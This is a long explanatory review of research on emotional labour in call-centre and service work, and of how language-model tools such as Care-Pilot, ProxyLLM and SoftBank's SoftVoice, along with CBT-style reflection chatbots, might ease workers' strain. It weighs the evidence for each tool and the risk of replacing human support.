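# Language models as emotional support for workers: effects on wellbeing and the risks of replacing people

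## Emotional strain at work and how a language model might ease it

Many jobs require people to stay calm and kind with customers, patients or callers who are angry, frightened or rude. Call-centre agents, nurses, receptionists and cabin crew do this for whole shifts, and the effort wears many of them down. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a conversation as it happens and write a fitting reply, and some developers now offer them to ease some of this strain. Whether they can depends on what causes the strain, which sociologists and psychologists had studied for decades before these tools existed.

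### Surface acting and deep acting

The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild coined the term emotional labour in her 1983 book *The Managed Heart*. She defined it as "the management of feeling to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display", done for a wage, and estimated that close to a third of jobs in the United States involved some of it. Soothing a child or cheering up a friend can take just as much effort, but Hochschild called that emotion work because it is unpaid. *What is emotional labour and how do we get it wrong* (City St George's, 2022) objects to the common habit of using one term for both.

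Hochschild described two ways workers manage their emotions on the job, and the psychologist Alicia Grandey (2000), in *Emotion Regulation in the Workplace*, tied them to laboratory research on emotion. An agent at an airline's call centre might, for example, speak to a man whose flight has just been cancelled. He asks whether anyone there knows how to do their job. She feels a flash of anger, but her employer's display rules (written or unwritten rules about which emotions staff should show) require her to be warm.

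An airline worker who is angry at a shouting customer can hide her anger. She slows her voice and tells him she understands how frustrating this must be, without meaning it. This is called surface acting. She shows a feeling she does not have, and her anger remains. She can also try to change how she feels by telling herself that he may be about to miss a wedding, and that he is shouting at the airline and not at her. If that works, her sympathy is more or less real. This is deep acting, and her method, reinterpreting a stressful event so that it hurts less, is called cognitive reappraisal. Hochschild's example was an airline that trained flight attendants to think of difficult passengers as children. Deep acting can also mean turning one's attention elsewhere. Grandey knew an aspiring opera singer who whistled arias while serving coffee because it put her in the mood the job required.

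The two methods differ in timing. Grandey borrowed a model from the psychologist James Gross in which a person can act early, by changing the situation or how they interpret it, or late, by changing only the emotion they show. A call centre worker can seldom change the situation, since she cannot choose her callers or walk away from them, so she usually has to change how she interprets it or control her face and voice.

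Experiments by Gross and others give some reason to think the timing matters. When people were asked to hide their sadness or disgust, they looked calmer but reported as much emotion as before, and their bodies stayed aroused. When Gross asked people to reappraise a disgusting film, they looked calmer and also said they felt less, although their bodies were no less aroused than those of people given no such instruction. In another experiment, taking a detached view of verbal harassment did lower arousal. Grandey points out that none of these people had to hide one emotion while displaying a different one, which the agent has to do.

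### What each kind of acting does to wellbeing

Grandey expected both surface acting and deep acting to go together with burnout, but later evidence supports this only for surface acting. *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (Hülsheger and Schewe, 2011) is a meta-analysis that statistically pooled results from 95 independent samples. Surface acting, and the mismatch between felt and required emotion, correlated at .39 to .48 with signs of poor wellbeing, which covered more than exhaustion, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these correlations gives a rough estimate that surface acting or the mismatch is associated with about 15 to 23% of the variation in wellbeing between workers. This is substantial for a single factor, though most of the variation is due to other causes. Deep acting had only weak links with poor wellbeing and correlated at .37 with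 client satisfaction.

QIC-WD's *Emotional Labor* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, draws on a 2013 meta-analysis that linked surface acting, but not deep acting, to burnout. In *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*, Humphrey (2023) pooled 175 studies and likewise concluded that emotional labour can harm or benefit workers depending on which kind of acting they use.

One popular explanation for why deep acting is nearly neutral is that it takes effort but also benefits the worker, because she feels authentic and clients respond well. *Why Do Emotional Labor Strategies Differentially Predict Exhaustion?* tested this by surveying workers three times a day for a week. It found no link between deep acting and effort, authenticity, rewarding interactions or exhaustion. Surface acting was linked to exhaustion, through effort and feeling fake. These results give only modest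 support for a language-model tool that coaches workers to reappraise. The coaching probably does no harm, but any relief would have to come from replacing surface acting.

Even that is uncertain because, as QIC-WD warns, the meta-analyses record associations, not causes. Exhaustion could be the cause of surface acting rather than its result. Xu, Cao and Huo, in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Emotional Labour in Hospitality and Tourism*, describe a theory in which workers who are already short of energy fall back on surface acting to save what they have left.

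It is also unclear how well the older findings apply to text chat, where a language model fits most easily into the work. *Digital emotional labor* (2026) drew on observations of service centres and interviews with staff and managers. Workers' emotions were more subdued in text chat, and they could revise a reply or paste in a prewritten one. But the replies often looked robotic, so workers had to make an effort to convince clients that they were human. The researchers doubt that the distinction between surface and deep acting fully fits this kind of work. A tool that drafts sympathetic replies could plausibly make the robotic impression worse.

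### Rude clients and burnout

Much of the strain starts with client incivility, meaning rude or demeaning treatment. *Exploring Customer Incivility in the Service Sector* (Bhutto, Dineva and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of it and distinguishes it from abuse, which is openly hostile, and from bullying, in which someone repeatedly targets the same person. The intent behind incivility is ambiguous, so a passenger who is rude to an airline agent about a cancelled flight can always say he was only upset. He also runs little risk, because he doesn't work for the airline and will probably never speak to that agent again. The agent has to stay polite whatever he says, and the next rude caller will be someone else, so there is no relationship to repair.

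Customer incivility is common, at least on older figures. *“Killing them with kindness”?* cites a 2004 survey of 198 call-centre agents, in which 60% reported that a client had yelled at or insulted them within the past week. Some of that yelling was surely open abuse, which is harder to separate from incivility in survey data than in definitions. *Emotional Intelligence Mitigates the Effects of Customer Incivility on Surface Acting* (Szczygiel and Bazińska, 2021) surveyed 315 retail workers and 292 client service workers. Those who experienced more incivility were more exhausted, and surface acting accounted statistically for part of the link.

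Burnout is the long-term result that employers and researchers worry about most. It has three parts, which Grandey describes roughly as a sequence. Repeated effort to control one's emotions leads to emotional exhaustion, a lasting lack of energy. To protect themselves, workers then detach from clients and start treating them as objects or cases, which psychologists call depersonalisation. Finally, they come to feel that they achieve little. Not every study measures all three parts. Popucza, Eriksson and Eriksson (2025), in *Emotional demands, burnout, and mental wellbeing in healthcare, care, and service work*, defined burnout as exhaustion and disengagement, and many other studies measure exhaustion alone. Two studies that both report "less burnout" may therefore have measured different things.

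### Why colleagues help, and what happens without them

Workers have long turned to colleagues after a bad call. Grandey cites a study of 49 employees in which 36 coped with difficult clients by talking to colleagues or leaving the work floor. Talking about an upsetting event helps people cope with it. Support may also reduce the need to act cheerful, since a worker who feels good about the people around her may actually have some of the cheerfulness her job requires. A colleague can reappraise a customer's anger for her, for example by saying, "He's not angry at you, they've cancelled three flights today."

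Das Swain, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *AI on My Shoulder*, explain why this help is often missing. Workers can't easily consult a colleague while an angry client waits for an answer, and colleagues sometimes take the client's side. More client service staff also now work from home. Das Swain and colleagues cite research that remote work weakens social support, though they did not measure this themselves.

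Work psychologists explain why such shortages matter with the job demands and resources model, in which strain grows when a job's demands exceed the resources people have to meet them. Demands include rude callers, long queues and strict display rules. Resources include time, helpful colleagues and the authority to fix the client's problem. Suppose two agents take the same call. One is allowed to rebook the caller with a rival airline and then take five minutes off the phone. The other has to recite the refund policy and pick up the next call in ten seconds. The model predicts more strain for the second agent, although both heard the same insults. A 1993 study that Grandey cites offers some support, as workers with more autonomy were less exhausted, both in jobs with a lot of emotional labour and in jobs with little. Because the model counts almost anything helpful as a resource, it is better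 for finding possible sources of relief than for predicting how much a particular tool will help.

### Four uses of a language model, and what each might replace

An employer could bring a language model into the agent's day in four ways, and they act on different parts of the problem.

- Support during the conversation. While the man is still complaining, a panel on her screen offers a kinder reading of his behaviour or reminds her that the cancellation was not her fault. Care-Pilot, the assistant that Das Swain and colleagues built, works this way in text chat. The aim is to give her some of what a colleague would have given.

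- Support afterwards. On her break she tells a chatbot about the call, or it takes her through some questions about what happened. Researchers have begun to study hospitality workers who do this, as in *Customer Mistreatment and Venting to Conversational AI*.

- Help with the task. The model finds the rebooking rule and drafts the reply, and leaves her feelings alone. This may still ease the strain, because a man with a new flight has less to shout about.

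- Handling the client alone. A chatbot deals with the man and she never meets him, unless it passes him on to her. Such a transfer from a chatbot to a human worker is an escalation.

Emotional support gives a call-centre worker more resources, while help with the task makes each call less demanding. A chatbot that handles some calls alone leaves her with fewer, but the remaining calls may be harder on average.

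Any of these uses can add to what workers and clients already have or substitute for something else. There are three kinds of substitution. An employer can use AI in place of client-facing staff, as when the chatbot takes the calls and the airline employs fewer agents. It can also replace human support for workers, as when a company buys a wellbeing chatbot and stops paying for a counsellor, or when a supervisor no longer checks in after a bad call because the software does. The third kind, using AI in place of improvements to the job, is the easiest to overlook because nothing visibly disappears. The gap between calls stays at ten seconds, and the employer points to the support tool when staff complain. Bhutto and colleagues favour organisational policies that rely less on the resilience of individual workers, whereas a tool that only helps an agent endure rude callers still depends on that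 resilience.

Whether a worker loses anything by turning to a chatbot depends on what support they would otherwise have had. For someone working a night shift at home, with no colleague awake, a chatbot may not be replacing any other support.

### How to read the evidence

Studies of these tools use several kinds of evidence, and message ratings are the easiest to collect. Researchers show people a description of a rude client and a supportive message, and ask how empathetic or useful the message is. This is a reasonable way to compare two designs and reject a bad one, but the raters are usually reading at leisure about somebody else's client. An agent in the middle of a call has to read the same message while a client shouts at her. She may find it kind but get no relief from it, or resent having one more thing to read. To find out whether a tool makes workers feel better, researchers have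 to measure how workers feel when they use it and compare that with how they would have felt without it.

Surveys taken before and after a tool is introduced measure workers' wellbeing, but they are a poor way to judge whether the tool improved it. Employers tend to buy help when things are at their worst, and bad periods often pass on their own. The airline's cancellations, for example, may have stopped between surveys. The most exhausted agents may also have quit before the second survey, which would raise average wellbeing even if nobody felt better.

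A randomised trial deals with most of this by assigning people or teams by chance to receive the tool or not, so that both groups experience the same season and the same cancellations. Assigning whole teams makes sense where agents sit together and share tips. An agent who spends five minutes with a chatbot also gets five minutes off the phone, so unless the comparison group gets a break as well, the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the break. A trial with too few workers can miss a real benefit.

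Trials often report their results as an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If exhaustion scores at the call centre run from 0 to 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect size of 0.2 means that agents with the tool score 0.3 points lower on average than those without it, and 0.5 means 0.75 points lower. If the scores also follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 makes the average agent with the tool less exhausted than about 58% of those without it, compared with 50% for a tool that has no effect. The correlations for surface acting are on a different scale, so the .39 can't be compared directly with an effect size of 0.2.

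An agent may truthfully report feeling calmer a minute after reading a message, and that relief has some value. But burnout builds up over months, so a trial that ends after a single shift cannot detect a change in it.

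## Choosing support during a difficult client conversation

Das Swain and colleagues used a language model to generate a customer complaint for testing Care-Pilot, their assistant for chat agents. In the exchange, an airline passenger has waited on hold for over an hour about a delayed bag. When he reaches an agent by chat, he complains about the wait, and she apologises and asks for his claim number. He sends it, asks how many times he has to repeat himself, and after another apology writes, "When the hell can I expect my baggage?" The exchange is a fair example of ordinary client incivility, and a support tool could help the agent with it in three ways.

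A reframing tool leaves the passenger's words unchanged and shows the agent a message beside the chat, suggesting that he is upset about the bag and not about her. A softening tool changes his words before she reads them, to something like "Could you tell me when my baggage will arrive?" A drafting tool shows her what he wrote and writes a sympathetic reply for her to check and send.

Softening comes first. The agent never sees the rude version, so she has less to be angry about. Reframing comes after she has read it and, if it works, helps her with deep acting. Drafting comes last and takes over part of the surface acting. She may be as angry as before, but she no longer has to come up with kind words while angry, which probably saves effort. Drafting could also make her feel more fake, because the kind words aren't hers, and feeling fake seems to be part of what makes surface acting exhausting.

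### Reframing the situation for the worker

Care-Pilot runs on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The agent doesn't ask for a message or describe how she feels, because the researchers assumed she wouldn't have time. The model has to infer what she is thinking from the chat alone. It does this with a chain of prompts, each using the output of the one before.

1. Summarise the situation. The model fills in a template with the client's complaint, his emotional state, his behaviour towards the agent (with a quotation as evidence) and how that behaviour makes her look. The last item is there because the researchers treat incivility as a threat to self-esteem, which makes people want to hit back. For the delayed bag, the summary might end with the agent looking slow and careless.

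2. Infer the agent's negative thought. The prompt contains six examples of people in conflict with a boss, a friend or a neighbour, with thoughts such as "He's insulting me". Here the thought might be "He's blaming me for something I didn't do."

3. Produce a reframe. Three worked examples show the model how to turn such a thought into a less hurtful reading of the same event. They come from a dataset that mental health practitioners helped to develop, and the researchers picked cases of confrontation and blame.

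4. Address it to the agent. The people in the examples were reflecting on their own lives, so the reframe comes out in the first person. A final prompt turns it into two or three sentences addressed to "you".

The message for the delayed bag first reminds the agent that the customer's frustration "is about their situation, not you". It then advises her to stay calm, ask clear questions to get all the information she needs, and reassure him that she is dedicated to fixing the problem quickly.

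The opening is a reappraisal that a good colleague might offer. The advice after it is weaker, because the passenger has already given his claim number and phone number and complained about repeating himself, so another round of clear questions could easily make things worse. He wants to know when the bag will come, and the agent may have no way to find out. A human worker who wrote a message for the same exchange recognized this and told the agent she was stuck between an understandably upset customer and a system that couldn't help him fast enough.

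The chain can also misidentify what the agent is thinking. If she is thinking, "We've lost this man's bag and I can't do anything about it," a message about not taking things personally does little for her, because her problem is that she lacks the authority or information to help.

A calmer reading is not always the right one, either. If a client makes a racist remark, the remark is about the agent, and a panel that blamed it on a delayed bag would also be insulting. Das Swain and colleagues accept that workers should not have to tolerate threats or obscene language, and they want tools like theirs to follow the employer's rules for such cases. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, had five language models choose how 50 fictional characters would behave in 500 social situations. The models mostly chose deep acting over faking an emotion or expressing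 emotion openly. The study involved no workers, but it gives some reason to suspect that a model will recommend rethinking the situation by default, even when the agent ought to fetch a supervisor. Developers may have to correct for this.

### How Care-Pilot's messages compared with human ones

Before trying Care-Pilot on anyone, the researchers checked the quality of its messages. They generated 45 incidents of client incivility at airlines, hotels and mobile phone companies, based on real complaints from Twitter. They then paid 116 client service workers to write supportive messages as if to a colleague, and another 143 to rate human and Care-Pilot messages side by side without knowing which was which. The raters judged how well each message would help the agent overcome her feelings, using seven-point scales for sincerity, compassion, warmth, actionability (whether it offered practical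 help) and relatability (whether it fitted the agent's situation).

Across 552 pairs, Care-Pilot scored higher on all five measures. The effect size for overall perceived empathy was about 0.36, between small and medium. Care-Pilot's advantage was largest for actionability (0.48) and smallest for relatability (0.19).

The human messages were fairly easy to beat. They were written by strangers who earned $8 for half an hour's work on six incidents and had at most a few lines of description of the agent. Some messages were thoughtful, but others were as perfunctory as "Try your best for the client". The researchers used software to score the messages for emotional warmth. The human ones ranged from no warmth to strong warmth, while almost all of Care-Pilot's were mildly warm. Care-Pilot's average lead may therefore come partly from having fewer bad messages, and a friend at the next desk could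 still do better.

Length may also have helped Care-Pilot's ratings. Its messages averaged 57 words, compared with 34 for the human ones, and raters may take a long message as a sign of effort. But agents need time to read them. At a typical speed of 240 words a minute, 57 words take about 14 seconds, and Care-Pilot produces a new message every time the client writes. Its messages were also harder to read, requiring about 16 years of education by a standard readability formula, compared with 12 for the human ones. Agents using the real tool would also know that software wrote the message, which can change how empathetic it seems.

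The chain of prompts appears to be worth the effort. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a single instruction instead, its messages averaged about 370 words, too long to read in the middle of a chat. An employer who uses a general chatbot with a one-line prompt should expect considerably worse results.

### Trying Care-Pilot on rude clients

In the second study, 20 client service workers in the United States used Care-Pilot during simulated chats. The clients were language models instructed to be rude. To add pressure, the researchers told participants that the clients' ratings would decide their bonuses, although everyone got the full $50. The simulation seems to have been realistic enough to provoke people. Some laughed defensively or rolled their eyes, and one said his adrenaline was peaking.

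Each participant practised on a polite client, then handled another polite client and two rude ones. Throughout, they had a panel with guidance on solving the client's problem. For the second rude client, they also had Care-Pilot's reframing panel and a label showing how negative the client's mood was.

After each client, participants rated the demands on them on a five-point scale. They reported lower demands with the reframing panel (p = 0.09), meaning that if the panel made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, though this paper set its limit at 10%. The survey also asked participants about their available resources, mood and energy, and the researchers found no significant difference on their other measures. If the panel had no effect and the answers to those four questions were unrelated, at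 least one would still reach p = 0.09 or lower about 31% of the time.

The order of the clients is a bigger problem. The supported conversation always came last, when participants knew the software and had already dealt with one rude client without the panel. Practice could explain the whole gain. On the other hand, participants may also have been tired by then, which could have reduced the gain, and the statistical test treated the conversations as if different people had held them, which usually makes a real effect harder to detect. The result therefore doesn't show whether the panel is useful. Giving half the participants the panel with their first rude client would have helped to answer that.

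The panel did not shorten conversations with rude clients, which took about 12.1 minutes without it and 12.2 with it, although participants needed fewer exchanges (5 on average, down from about 6). Each exchange therefore took longer, roughly 2.4 minutes instead of 2.0, partly because the study required participants to rate every panel before they could continue.

Participants rated the reframing panel about as helpful as the task guidance, and both as more helpful than the mood label. This is encouraging, because a panel about feelings could easily have irritated them. The mood label's lower rating makes sense, because an agent can already tell that a client who writes "When the hell can I expect my baggage?" is annoyed.

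The interviews give a better idea of how reframing might work. One worker was about to tell a client there was no need to be rude, but changed her reply after reading that the client was upset about the situation and not with her. This could be deep acting or surface acting in response to a prompt, since a politer reply doesn't prove she felt calmer. Another worker described something closer to a change in feeling. She said the panel let her think that she would probably be upset too in the client's place.

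One of the participants' two main complaints was that the messages were repetitive. One participant expected them to become less useful over time, and another was already rushing through them during a session that lasted at most 90 minutes. Over a shift of perhaps 40 chats, an agent would read many variations on "it's not about you". A participant who supervises others suggested highlighting the main point so that agents could see it at a glance. The researchers think the tool should appear only when a client is actually rude, which would require it to detect rudeness reliably.

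The other complaint was that Care-Pilot has never done the job. Participants valued colleagues who had faced the same thing and could explain how they handled it, and one described talking with colleagues about a shared client as therapeutic. Care-Pilot's messages used "I" and "we" far less often than the human ones, which fits this complaint, but adding those words would only falsely imply that the software had experience. The researchers suggest a more honest approach, in which the tool recommends a colleague who recently had a similar client.

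Several participants thought new staff would benefit most. Repetition is less of a drawback in training, because trainees are meant to learn the habit and then stop using the panel. One supervisor also hoped that Care-Pilot would spare her from constantly watching how her agents treated clients, a use that comes close to monitoring.

### Softening what the client writes

Even a perfect reframing message reaches the agent only after the insult. *ProxyLLM* (Jo and Seo, 2025) is designed to stop insults from reaching the agent at all. It is a Chrome extension, so an employer can use it with existing web-based customer service software.

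When the agent opens a message, the add-on hides the text and shows a waiting notice. A simple program, with some help from a language model, scores the message's sentiment from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). If the score is negative, a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta) rewrites the message, and the add-on shows the new version in place of the original. The basic prompt asks only for more polite text. Agents can also choose a neutral preset, which removes emotional and subjective language, or a positive one, which makes the message more upbeat, or write their own instruction.

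The neutral setting might change the passenger's question to "When will my baggage arrive?", which loses little. The positive setting might change it to "I'm looking forward to getting my baggage back! Could you let me know when to expect it?" An agent who answered that cheerfully would be surprised by the passenger's actual mood.

Jo and Seo's evaluation used only ten pairs of messages, each a negative enquiry and its rewritten version. Three commercial language models scored the messages for sentiment. The originals averaged between −0.48 and −0.66 and the rewrites between 0.18 and 0.28, so the tone did become more positive. The simple scoring program gave the same rewrites a much higher score, 0.83. This is a worry because the program also helps to decide which messages need rewriting.

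None of this shows that the tool helps anyone. No workers took part, and the evaluation scored only tone, so a rewrite that dropped the complaint could have earned an excellent score. Ten messages would also be far too few to check accuracy, because even if a person had compared all ten rewrites with the originals and found every fact intact, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in four.

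### Softening angry voices

On the phone, much of the hostility is in the caller's voice. SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms company, began developing what it called "emotion canceling" with researchers at the University of Tokyo (SoftBank, 2024) and launched it as a product named SoftVoice in February 2026. SoftVoice measures features such as pitch and loudness and makes an aggressive voice sound calmer to the agent without changing the caller's words. Nearshore Americas, a trade publication, reported that an earlier prototype lowered high-pitched female voices and raised male ones.

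Support during difficult client conversations is particularly relevant in Japan, where the labour ministry requires companies to protect staff from *kasuhara* (short for "customer harassment") from October 2026.

SoftBank (2026) reports that in development tests, its software cut an index of perceived anger by more than 30% compared with unprocessed audio, with no measurable harm to call quality or to the time agents spent on calls. *Japan's SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026), a newspaper report carried by Asia News Network, states that pilot trials reduced employees' "mental burdens" by over 30%. These are very different claims, because the software could make callers sound less angry, as intended, and still leave agents exhausted. SoftBank's account mentions only the anger index, so a buyer should assume that the 30% refers to how the voice sounds until the company publishes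 a measure of how agents feel.

SoftVoice can also play automated warnings, in three stages, to callers who are abusive or stay on the line too long. This may be more useful than softening the caller's voice. It is hard for an agent who must always sound warm to tell a caller to stop shouting, and a recorded warning does it for her. The warning also puts some pressure on the caller to behave better, which softening his voice does not do.

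### What softening can hide

A SoftBank official defended the design to Asia News Network, saying that harassment and legitimate complaints are often hard to tell apart, so it is best to remove only the upsetting part and leave the content alone. This aim is reasonable, but emotion and content can't be cleanly separated.

Software that softens a client's message before an agent reads it can remove information the agent needs. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) includes examples of Apple's software rewriting emotional sentences in several styles. Given "Oh, my God! I've been cheated!", the friendly style produced "I'm feeling a bit disappointed and let down." A bank's agent who received only that version would not know that the customer was reporting fraud. The professional style kept the accusation, with "I have been deceived!" People normally use Apple's tool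 on their own writing and can reject a bad version, but an agent who sees only the softened message can't compare it with the original.

Neutral rewrites can lose urgency just as easily. A client might write to an electricity company, "This is a nightmare, my father's oxygen machine is on battery and you people do NOTHING." The message is rude, but the agent can also tell from the capital letters and the panic that it should be dealt with first. A neutral rewrite might mention the oxygen machine and still read like a routine enquiry. Threats raise the opposite problem because they can be polite. A filter that looks for negative language could let "I know what time your office closes, see you then" through unchanged while rewriting the frightened client's message.

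Voice softening avoids some of this because it leaves the words of a spoken threat unchanged. But a frightened caller, like an aggressive one, may be loud and high-pitched. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Emotional Support Delivery in Text-Based Community Safety Reporting*, cite research showing that voices carry information about a person's mental state beyond the words. A system that mistakes fear for aggression would remove some of that information from the calls where it matters most.

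Softening could also make an agent worse at calming people down. If a furious client sounds only mildly irritated to her, she may answer briskly, and the client may conclude that she doesn't care. And if agents rarely see how badly some clients behave, they will report less of it. The employer would then have less reason to bar repeat offenders or fix whatever is making clients so angry, and softening would take the place of those improvements to the job.

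A more cautious design removes the abuse but keeps the anger. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) had a language model replace only vulgar or toxic expressions, keep the emotional tone, and leave everything else unchanged, including the punctuation. In this style the passenger would ask, "When on earth can I expect my baggage?" However, human reviewers corrected the model's drafts, which there is no time to do in a live chat.

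An employer who still wants to soften client messages can reduce the risk by letting agents see the original with one click and by exempting any message that mentions injury, danger, fraud or legal action. It also helps to test the tool on old messages first and have staff check that the rewrites keep every fact and threat. Finding no serious errors in 300 messages would suggest a failure rate below about 1%, but a large call centre might still get several bad rewrites a day at that rate.

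### Drafting the empathetic reply

When a language model drafts replies, the agent sees everything the client wrote and gets help with the part of the job that display rules govern most closely. Some general-purpose assistants already draft replies. Quartz quotes researchers describing one workplace tool whose suggestions prioritized more empathetic replies.

Liu and colleagues built a more specialised model for campus safety dispatchers, who answer students' text reports of noise, harassment and other problems through an app called LiveSafe. In 8,239 incidents from 2018 and 2019, dispatchers gave less emotional support during the working day and at institutions that had used the app for longer. The researchers trained the model on these chats to suggest supportive replies. In automatic scoring and surveys, its replies gave more consistent and effective support than those of the dispatchers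 or general language models.

This is decent evidence that a model can write a kind message to a distressed person, but it provides little evidence about the dispatchers' own strain. The researchers hope such tools will ease burnout, but none of their research questions covered it. The falling support could be a sign of worn-out staff, in which case drafts might relieve them. It could equally reflect new procedures or a different mix of incidents, in which case the drafts would improve the service without making the dispatchers' work easier.

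The agent also has to check every draft, which takes effort. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) had 12 peer supporters in Singapore chat with a simulated client while a language model suggested replies. Experts later assessed the transcripts, and their views did not always match the supporters'. A worker who is happy with a suggested reply may therefore misjudge its quality, at least in conversations about mental health.

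Kind wording has limits. The agent in the baggage exchange was a language model. It apologised twice, politely and at length, and promised to give the matter priority, but neither apology included any news of the bag. The simulated client had instructions to stay rude whatever happened, so his anger is not evidence that the apologies failed, but many real passengers would have reacted the same way. Adding a delivery date to the draft would help both agent and client more than a warmer apology.

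### What has happened in live work

Simulations don't capture repeated contact with the same clients, so the most useful evidence would come from real workplaces over weeks or months. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that tested Care-Pilot, ProxyLLM or SoftVoice in live work and measured workers' wellbeing. Das Swain and colleagues called for longer trials in real workplaces because the benefits of reappraisal may take a long time to appear. The closest evidence so far comes from studies of AI assistants with broader purposes.

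For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), Qin, Liu and colleagues spent a week at a power company's call centre in China and interviewed 13 workers. The centre's AI assistant transcribed calls, labelled callers' emotions and drafted text. Most workers ignored the emotion labels. One said the system relied mainly on volume and often mistook normal speech for a bad attitude, and workers could hear a caller's mood for themselves. Care-Pilot's mood label also received low ratings. Similar errors are a risk for any tool that relies on software to decide when a client is being difficult.

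One worker said the system might stop transcribing after 10 or 15 minutes, while emotional calls could run past 30. A reframing or drafting tool that depended on those transcripts would fail during the calls it was meant for. The system also had trouble transcribing strong accents and Cantonese. Workers valued the transcripts for helping them remember addresses and account details, a benefit unrelated to emotional support. But when the assistant offered several versions of a reply, the extra text got in their way. Qin and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant reduced or increased psychological strain overall, because they interviewed a small group at one site and had no logs of what workers did.

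*Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025) comes closer to measuring wellbeing. The study covers agents at a meal delivery company that had introduced AI for some staff. Agents who worked only in chat reported feeling better with AI, especially newer and weaker performers, but those who also worked in other channels felt worse. The researchers attribute this to AI changing what these agents compared their work with, which made the channels without it harder to bear. AI also made very positive feelings rarer, perhaps because agents found the work less fulfilling.

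Because the harm was to agents in mixed roles, an employer who pilots a tool in chat and surveys only chat staff would see an improvement and miss the people it had made worse off. The finding concerns AI assistance in general, so it can't show what a reframing panel would do, but it suggests that assuming a tool which helps with one part of the job leaves the rest unaffected is risky. The same researchers ran a year-long randomised field experiment on AI assistance with 138 agents and over 250,000 conversations. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* presents it as a study of when AI improves service and when it backfires. An experiment on that scale could also measure exhaustion.

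### Matching the design to the work

Without such trials, an employer has to choose largely by what happens when each tool fails. A bad reframing message wastes a few seconds and may annoy the agent, but she can still read the client's own words and ignore the panel. That makes reframing the safest of the three to try, preferably in a panel that agents can open when they want it. It suits text chat better than the phone, where an agent would have to read the message while listening to the client.

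A bad draft reaches the client if the agent is too tired or hurried to catch it. Drafting tools therefore suit routine complaints with well-known answers, and work best when they can also look up the facts. Agents should be free to discard drafts without explaining why, or they will end up sending words that someone else considers empathetic but that they don't mean.

Softening clients' messages is the hardest option to recommend, because the agent may never find out that it failed. A shop that handles returns might accept losing some nuance occasionally in exchange for fewer insults. An electricity supplier, a bank's fraud line or a clinic's reception desk should probably not soften messages by default. If staff there get a lot of abuse, recorded warnings and a clear right to end the call would protect them without hiding anything.

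## Choosing support after the conversation, from guided reflection to coaching

A tool used during a chat has a few seconds to help and has to infer what the agent is thinking. After the chat, she can spend twenty minutes explaining what is bothering her and working through it in her own words. An employer could offer her a single session of guided reflection with a chatbot, a programme of exercises over several weeks, or coaching towards her own goals with a chatbot or a human coach. Researchers have tried all of these with workers, but few studies have both used a language model and made a fair comparison.

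### Eleven questions about one problem

*User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026) tested guided reflection with 100 employees of a large US technology company. The company was apparently Microsoft, whose research arm employs some of the researchers and approved the study. In one text session, each employee discussed a stressful situation at work with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, the model behind Care-Pilot. The chatbot's instructions were to ask 11 set questions in order, acknowledge each answer, ask for more detail when an answer was vague, and leave the employee to write the reappraisal, which Care-Pilot writes itself.

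The questions draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy in which people examine how their thoughts affect their feelings and actions. Suppose an airline agent spends 25 minutes rebooking an elderly caller, and her supervisor then criticises her call times in front of the team. Her session might go like this.

1. The chatbot asks what happened, and she describes the call and the remark.
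2. It asks which part troubles her most. She could have taken the criticism in private, so it is the audience.
3. It asks what she is thinking. She writes that her supervisor only cares about numbers, that her colleagues now think she is slow, and that she may lose her job.
4. It asks which thought is the worst, and she picks her colleagues' opinion of her.
5. It asks what she feels when she thinks this. She feels ashamed and rather angry.
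6. It asks what she does when she feels that way, and what she avoids. She hurries her callers and has stopped eating lunch with the team.
7. It asks her to put all this in a chain of trigger, thought, feeling and behaviour. Hers runs from public criticism to "they think I'm slow", to shame, to hurrying callers and eating alone.
8. It asks whether the trigger justifies the strength of her reaction. She decides that the remark was unfair, but that it probably didn't change anyone's opinion of her.
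9. It asks how she might respond if she saw the event as a challenge and not a threat. She could ask her supervisor how to handle callers who need more time.
10. It asks what opportunity there might be in it. If the supervisor agrees to an exception for such callers, the whole team benefits.
11. It asks how this might change her reaction next time. She plans to ask for criticism in private.

The first seven questions are meant to separate the event from her interpretation of it and show what that interpretation leads her to do, not to make her feel better. The last four then have something definite to work on. In this example, the most useful discovery is probably the one at question 6, that by eating alone she has cut herself off from the people most likely to support her.

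The later questions lead workers towards a particular answer. Question 8 invites a worker to say that she has overreacted. If a caller had threatened to find out where she lives, she could answer that her reaction was entirely justified, and question 9 would still ask her to treat the threat as a challenge. One participant described a milder version of this problem, complaining that the chatbot assumed everyone involved was reasonable and wanted a solution, when the other team had already shown that they didn't. An employer who adopts these questions should let workers stop at question 8 and reach somebody with the power to act.

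### What one session changed

Participants rated their stress about the situation from 1 to 5 before and after the session. The average fell by 0.29, from 3.38 to 3.09, and the changes had a standard deviation of 0.83. Dividing the average drop by this standard deviation gives about 0.35. This figure only compares people with themselves half an hour earlier, so it is not equivalent to an effect size from a trial.

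Most participants probably reported no change. If the researchers used the standard form of their statistical test, their published figures imply that about 57 of the 100 gave the same rating both times. Because the scale had only five points, some of these people may have felt slightly better, but not enough to change their rating.

Participants also came to see stress as a little more useful. Their score on eight statements, such as one about stress helping them learn and grow, rose 1.70 points from 20.71. This result is less impressive than it looks, because questions 9 and 10 ask people to see their problem as a challenge and an opportunity, and participants then report whether they see stress that way.

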